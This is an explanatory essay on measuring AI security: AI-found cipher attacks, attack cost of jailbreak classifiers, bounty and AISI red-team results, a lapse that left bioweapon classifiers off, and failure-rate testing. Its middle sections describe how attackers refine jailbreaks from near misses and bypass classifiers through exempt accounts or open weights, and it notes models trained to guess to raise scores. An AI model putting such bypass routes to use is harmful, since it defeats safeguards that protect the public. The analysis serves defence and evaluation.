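### Attacks that AI found on ciphers

AI had already found more direct attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

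The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the two claims differ in how easily others can check them. The HAWK attack recovers keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can check it by running the code. A modest speed-up of an attack that takes too much computation to run is much harder to verify, even with a formal proof, because an expert has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

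Anthropic's next result, on 30 November, was a quantum attack on structured lattices. For lattices with a fixed number of components, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each component, which is much slower than expected.

The formula leaves out enormous factors, including one that rises steeply with the number of components, so it greatly understates the work needed to attack ML-KEM. For ML-KEM's n of 256, it gives 256^(log₂ 256), or 2^64, which would be an alarmingly small number of steps. CIRG estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-KEM, making it much less efficient than the attacks already known. The new attack gains most as n grows, but ML-KEM's stronger versions keep n at 256 and add components instead.

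*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommended that people using the standards do nothing for now. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the standards, but choosing the highest security level each application can support, because it expected the attack to improve. The estimated effort needed to break ML-KEM had not changed, but there was less reason to be confident that the estimate would last.

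### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that the warning concerned mathematical weaknesses that each company had found, while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some early coverage had instead linked the warning to the lattice attack. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods.

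Official responses support the claim that the weaknesses exist but add little detail. In a joint statement, the US cybersecurity bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA say the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" and pose no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

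Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including any elliptic curve except two large ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the larger curves and RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, noted that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm missing from its list is not necessarily insecure.

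It is also uncertain whether the discovery affects RSA. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that it does not. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

| System | What was public on 5 December 2026 |
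|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. The separate lattice attack is far from practical |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda infers a serious weakness. Nobody has officially confirmed one |
| RSA | A press report says it is unaffected. Prince advises assuming otherwise |
| AES | Anthropic's July attack applies only to a version with fewer rounds |
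| HAWK | Anthropic's July attack significantly weakens it, but it was still only a proposal |

The most important missing fact is how many steps an attack now takes. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h accepts that P-256 probably has much less than 128 bits of security, but doesn't know how much less. At 10^18 steps a second, an attack of 2^90 steps takes about 39 years, and one of 2^80 steps takes two weeks. People outside the companies and governments can't tell which is closer to the truth, so they have to take "no immediate threat" on trust.

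Withholding the methods is reasonable while people are replacing vulnerable systems. Meanwhile, the companies' actions may be better evidence than their reassurances. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the target date for completing their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so speed matters even if nobody can afford an attack today. For example, a medical record that must stay private for 30 years needs encryption that will resist attack for that long.

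The episode shows the main weakness of security based on the best known attack. According to the companies, the flaws had always been there, so the old estimates were too high even while people relied on them. But the field was unusually well prepared. Replacements existed, and most web browsers and servers already supported ML-KEM. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's haste because the replacements are relatively new. One answer is a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

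AI may eventually make the estimates more reliable. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is choosing new ones and could gain real confidence in those that AI fails to break. Gaining that confidence requires the companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG asked them to share what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each.

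### Why AI safeguards lack the same advantage

A cryptographic defender can vastly increase the computation an attack requires while adding relatively little to their own. AES uses 14 rounds of scrambling with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40% more work to use, but trying every key takes 2^128 times as long. If an attacker's computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits of key make up for it. A mathematical discovery can remove this advantage from a particular algorithm, but the defender can usually regain it by switching to another.

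No known AI safeguard has a comparable gap. Extra training made Gray Swan's automated attacker dozens of times more successful against Claude Opus 5, and developers have no model setting that makes attacks harder the way adding ten bits to a key does.

Part of the reason is probably that people attacking AI systems can learn from near misses. A jailbreak that almost works may produce half an answer or a hesitant refusal, and the attacker can keep what helped and change the rest. Guessing a cryptographic key gives no such feedback, because a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish just as a completely wrong key does. Stack canaries have the same weakness as AI systems when an attacker can check guesses one byte at a time.

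A cipher also has a secret key that separates its owner from everyone else, and it can treat every wrong key alike. An AI model has to answer a chemistry student but refuse a poisoner who may ask almost the same question. Its developer can lengthen the poisoner's search for a prompt that works, but so far that search is measured in hours of expert work, whereas finding a good cipher's key would take trillions of years.

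## Attack cost as the standard for jailbreak safeguards

Anthropic and the UK government have both published counts of those hours for safeguards meant to stop AI models from helping people build biological weapons or attack computers. Neither says that such help is impossible to get. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

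### Why developers claim a cost

A safeguard that has to tell chemistry students from poisoners will sometimes misjudge a request, and attackers can look for its mistakes. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It claims only that its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous parts, make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce".

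Making jailbreaks difficult may be enough protection against this kind of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a model gives an amateur weapon-maker little help unless its answers are reliable, specific and available for nearly every step. Amateurs can't check the science, so one leaked answer doesn't help them much. A universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a forbidden area, is much more dangerous because it leaves the model nearly unguarded. Anthropic therefore tries to make universal jailbreaks difficult and expects some narrower ones to succeed.

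### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, built their safeguard in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model with no training to refuse wrote example questions and answers for each item. Other software translated and reworded them and added known jailbreaks.
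3. The researchers trained two classifiers on the examples. One reads what the user types, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears.
4. If the second classifier becomes confident enough that the answer is harmful, the system stops it mid-sentence.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best attempt got six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

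This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The testing time was also spread across many people. The researchers' best estimate of the total was 4,720 hours, or about 12 for each person invited. Not everyone invited will have taken part, so the active testers averaged more, but people who broke similar systems in later tests typically needed about 30 hours.

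Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants broke the defence after five days, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Earlier testers had spent roughly as many hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Their "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" only recorded how long one group had failed, so anyone who read it as the minimum effort needed would have been misled.

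### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement. Its main classifier reads an answer together with the question that prompted it, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. To save money, a very simple classifier called a probe first checks the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags goes on to the main classifier.

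The researchers paid people to attack four systems. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Time to find them | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the 4 that answered all eight questions | 0.073% | 100 |
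| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the 1 that answered all eight | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours | 0.050% | 3.5 |

People attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The saving in computation is large and easy to believe. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker, because people attacked it less. At the earlier design's rate of failure, they would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they measured 0.073% for the earlier design, so most of that improvement came before the new system.

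According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This may matter more than any of the figures above, because it shows that the result depended on who was attacking the system.

### How long experts take to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Breaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, and breaking the second took more than seven hours.

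That is about a fortyfold increase, or a little over five bits of security in cryptographic terms. But the two times measure different things, because the expert broke the first system with an already public jailbreak and had to invent a new one for the second. If someone published the new jailbreak, others might also break the second system in minutes until its developer responded.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and even the well-defended ones were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. AISI thinks the difference comes mostly from how much effort companies put into their defences, so a buyer can infer little from the attack cost measured for one product and subject about the attack cost for another.

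AISI tested Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to multi-step tasks, but did not get the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had little time and were adapting their methods to a new kind of test.

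### Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that safeguards are also the only difference between the latest pair, released in November. Anyone who completely defeats these safeguards therefore gets access to the restricted model.

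SC Media summarises Anthropic's own tests. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. An automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. After five days of work, the testing company Trajectory Labs got a model protected by an earlier version of the safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

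People soon disagreed about whether the safeguards had held. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the restriction as broken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one.

The question became more urgent when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. During the suspension, Willison quoted a news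 report that said one way out was to make sure Anthropic's models "can't be jailbroken", though the report added that this might be impossible. Anthropic was claiming to have raised the cost of an attack, while at least some people were asking for a fix that would rule out jailbreaks altogether.

Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, so that companies and governments can describe a jailbreak in the same terms. It scores four things:

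| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on one vulnerability only |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
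| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months, or a trusted person is keeping it secret |

The scores combine into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

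Scoring jailbreaks this way is more useful than arguing about whether a model "has been jailbroken", and it reflects the fact that a jailbreak's danger depends on what else is available. But a score can quickly go out of date, because a technique known only to one trusted researcher gets zero for discoverability until somebody posts it online, when it gets full marks. The scale also relies on judgements about how much capability a jailbreak adds. The developer is often best placed to make these judgements, but has an interest in keeping the scores low. By Anthropic's account, for instance, the capability gain from the Amazon finding was close to zero.

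### What a count of hours leaves out

Finding a jailbreak is a fixed cost, which somebody pays once. Using it costs much less. If finding it costs D, each use costs u, and N people share it, then each of them pays on average

D/N + u

Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak. The jailbreak costs $8,000 to find, or $8 each if 1,000 people share the cost. AISI's figures of seven hours and 10 minutes show roughly how large the difference between finding and using a jailbreak can be. In practice, the first person usually pays the whole $8,000 and the rest pay only for their own time, so the number of hours mainly measures the first person's cost.

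Automation lowers D itself. Cunningham and colleagues' expert attackers used automated tools, and *The Attacker Moves Second* used them too. An AI model that can find obscure bugs in PHP may also be good at finding weaknesses in a classifier. If so, computation could replace the seven hours of an expert's time, and an attack cost that a developer measured with human testers in January might be wrong by summer.

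Besides requiring skilled labour, a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks of the earlier classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An amateur who gets answers that poor may be worse off than the hour count suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues note how much the loss varied, and expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce quality less.

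An attacker can avoid the classifiers by stealing the account of a customer who is exempt from them. In 2025 Anthropic described exempting some users after manually checking their organisation and its security. An attacker can also use a less protected model. Anthropic (2026) reports cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5 was available for only the last part of that period, so this is weak evidence that its safeguards led people to use other models. Still, the relevant attack cost is the lowest across all routes to the same help, which a test of one safeguard can't measure.

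An attacker's cheapest option is often a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have been openly released. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, where the developer cannot see misuse, close an account or update the model. AISI says users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse and switch off any classifier that came with it. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data might help, because there would be less for an attacker to unlock, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

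At the end of 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected other companies to offer similar models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. A safeguard on one company's model therefore gives governments and defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It could be very useful in cybersecurity, where people can use the time to repair software. It is less useful against biological weapons unless somebody uses the time to improve defenses such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

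### How defenders make attackers pay again

Developers who run their own models reply that an attacker has to find a new jailbreak each time the developer blocks the old one. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and works for a year, the attacker spends 40 hours a year. If the developer notices and blocks each one within a week, an attacker who wants continuous access has to find 52 a year. At 40 hours each, that takes 2,080 hours, the equivalent of a full-time job.

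Attackers also have less reason to share a jailbreak, because one that thousands of people use is easier to notice. Anthropic has paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes a plan to keep 30 days of customers' data for the most capable models. Anthropic says it caught several people misusing customers' accounts only by looking across many requests.

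Account bans add to the cost of an attack, but only by the price and trouble of getting another account. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700. The low reversal rate might mean the bans were accurate or the appeals process was strict.

Defending against jailbreaks also takes repeated effort. After the Amazon report, Anthropic spent more than two weeks investigating it and training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Fable 5's safeguards were already annoying some security professionals, one of whom told reporters that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered them. If every patch makes the model a little less useful, a developer can't keep adding patches indefinitely.

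The 2,080-hour calculation also assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak. Someone who finds one, tells nobody and uses it twice may never trigger a patch. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own models, that the biggest surprise about the classifiers is how much better AISI is at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This suggests that without AISI, some of those jailbreaks would have gone unnoticed for longer.

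How much this matters depends on how long an attacker needs the model's help. Anthropic thinks serious help with a biological weapon would require repeated conversations over weeks, which would give monitoring and patching time to work. Mowshowitz is less sure, because a group that already has most of the necessary skills may be stuck on one problem that a single good answer could solve. Both views are plausible, for different attackers. Making attackers repeat their effort is a good defence against the amateur that Sharma and colleagues had in mind, but a poor one against a competent team with one gap in its knowledge.

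### Eleven months without the classifiers

All these measurements apply only when the safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

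The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing those records could have noticed. The contractors had been vetted by outside firms, many of which could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models. That attacker would then have needed no jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

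The 1,736-hour test used a working system, and Cunningham and colleagues published it in January 2026, while the gap was still open. The gap did not make their figures less accurate, but the figures did not apply to the contractors' traffic. The 2025 test had a smaller fault of the same kind. An error in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

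Anthropic seems to have been lucky. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few could have had harmless or harmful purposes. The search relied on one model to screen 133 million exchanges, so it could have missed something, but a large weapons project would have been hard to overlook.

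Anthropic corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about. Mowshowitz concludes that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak. Software engineers' standard way to catch this kind of failure is to test every route into the system daily with harmless requests that the safeguard should block, and to raise an alarm if one gets an answer. A developer who publishes the hours needed to break a safeguard could also publish the share of traffic the safeguard covers and the results of those daily tests.

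## Failure rates as the standard and what testing can show

AI systems also fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. A self-driving car may misjudge a gap in traffic, or a chatbot may invent a court case for a lawyer who asked an honest question. A failure rate is a more natural standard for these failures than for prompt injection, because ordinary users encounter them more or less by chance. But showing that the rate is low takes many trials.

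### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot answers 300 medical questions, picked at random from those its users ask, without one dangerous mistake. Its failure rate could still be above zero. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, if each answer is independently dangerous with probability p, the chance of a clean test of n questions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test 5% of the time:

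1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a test of 300 answers finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 1%, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

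One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so a developer who wants to claim a rate below one in a million needs three million answers, all checked and found free of failures.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this strict target with a calculation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so at that rate there is about a 10% chance that any given one of an aircraft's many critical systems will cause a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet.

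By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did similar calculations at NASA for a stricter requirement of at most a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A computer that barely met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

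One shortcut they considered is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less.

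Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure each version's failure rate and calculate how often two would fail together.

The calculation depends on the versions failing independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Testers also can't rule out rare shared failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The same doubt applies to using one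 AI model to check another, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Butler and Finelli concluded that people must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up trying to confirm the original one by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that no method could validate such a low failure rate in advance. They did not deny that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches had reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year, but engineers knew this from running a great many of them.

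Aviation certification guidelines set no numerical limit for software errors and ask for good engineering practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. They preferred to design the wider system so that its safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. For example, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. A tester could confirm that rate with 30,000 trials without a failure. Designing the wider system this way is also good advice for AI, because adding an independent safeguard is much easier than testing one component a billion times.

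### Self-driving cars

Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so even rare accidents produce a lot of data. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

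If self-driving cars had about the same death rate as human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%, and about 96 deaths would be expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The table shows its results up to June 2026, with approximate crash counts calculated from the reductions it published.

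| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Three serious crashes is a small number, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only about nine, compared with 58 for human drivers.

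At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would barely count as evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers takes some care because Waymo has to report even minor contact to the US government, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The company concentrates on crashes serious enough to hurt someone or set off an airbag, whoever was at fault. It takes the human figures from police records in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7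 million miles.

For crashes with any injury, Waymo also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of them. The conclusion does not depend on this assumption, because without it the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a useful check because it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. The researchers read descriptions of hundreds of incidents involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars were often hit from behind but rarely hit another vehicle that way.

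The two analyses give very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 for a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports. Waymo's cars look much safer than human drivers by both measures, but a company with a smaller advantage could look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on which area it chose.

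The Waymo results have several limits. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo can't fully adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not mean driving as well as a careful person. Waymo combines miles from many software versions, and a new version could be worse. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

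Even so, Waymo is probably the best example of the failure-rate standard working for AI. The failure is easy to define, the company publishes its mileage, and outsiders can check most of the data. But most of the evidence came after the cars were carrying passengers. Before each release, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and it says the crash statistics do not settle whether it is.

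### False statements by language models

People often call it a hallucination when a language model states something false as fact. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, so the model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. The researchers use an old statistical result: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the share of cases the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, provided it always gives a date.

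Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that admits ignorance, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 75%, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

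OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. On accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

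OpenAI therefore denies that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Other researchers have claimed the opposite. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a proof that works roughly like this:

1. List all the models that anyone could build, and list all possible questions.
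2. Define the true answer to the first question as something the first model does not say, the true answer to the second question as something the second model does not say, and so on.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

The proof counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." This definition explains most of the disagreement with OpenAI. The proof also uses true answers constructed so that the models get them wrong, so it reveals little about how often a model will be wrong about the real world. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) makes this objection. A model that was wrong about one question in a trillion would still satisfy the theorem, though few users would object to that error rate.

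OpenAI seems right that false answers are avoidable in principle. But a program that declines nearly every question is of little use, and a general assistant has to judge when its answers are unreliable on subjects its developers never tested. Training such an assistant to decline is a mitigation, best measured by how often it still states something false.

Published hallucination rates need careful reading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports one for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part. By the same method, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 75/76, or 99%, and GPT-5-thinking-mini's would be 26/78, or 33%.

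The 99% rate for o4-mini leaves out the questions it answered correctly. It was wrong on 75% of all the questions. Comparing models by this rate alone can mislead. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten. Its hallucination rate is 60%. A second model answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines the other 54, so its rate is 10%. Both made six false statements, but the first was far more helpful. The rate measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, so a buyer also needs to know the share of correct answers and how hard the questions are compared with those people will actually ask.

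### Failures too rare to sample

It is hard to judge total harm from a failure rate without knowing the number of uses. More than a billion people use AI. If they each ask one question a day, and one answer in 10 million is dangerous, AI will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. A hospital that asks the same model 1,000 questions a day would get a dangerous answer about once every 27 years.

Testing before release cannot easily detect such a rate. A test of 10,000 questions with no dangerous answers gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, which allows up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day from a billion questions. The developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure to show that the average is below one a day, the same number as for aviation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

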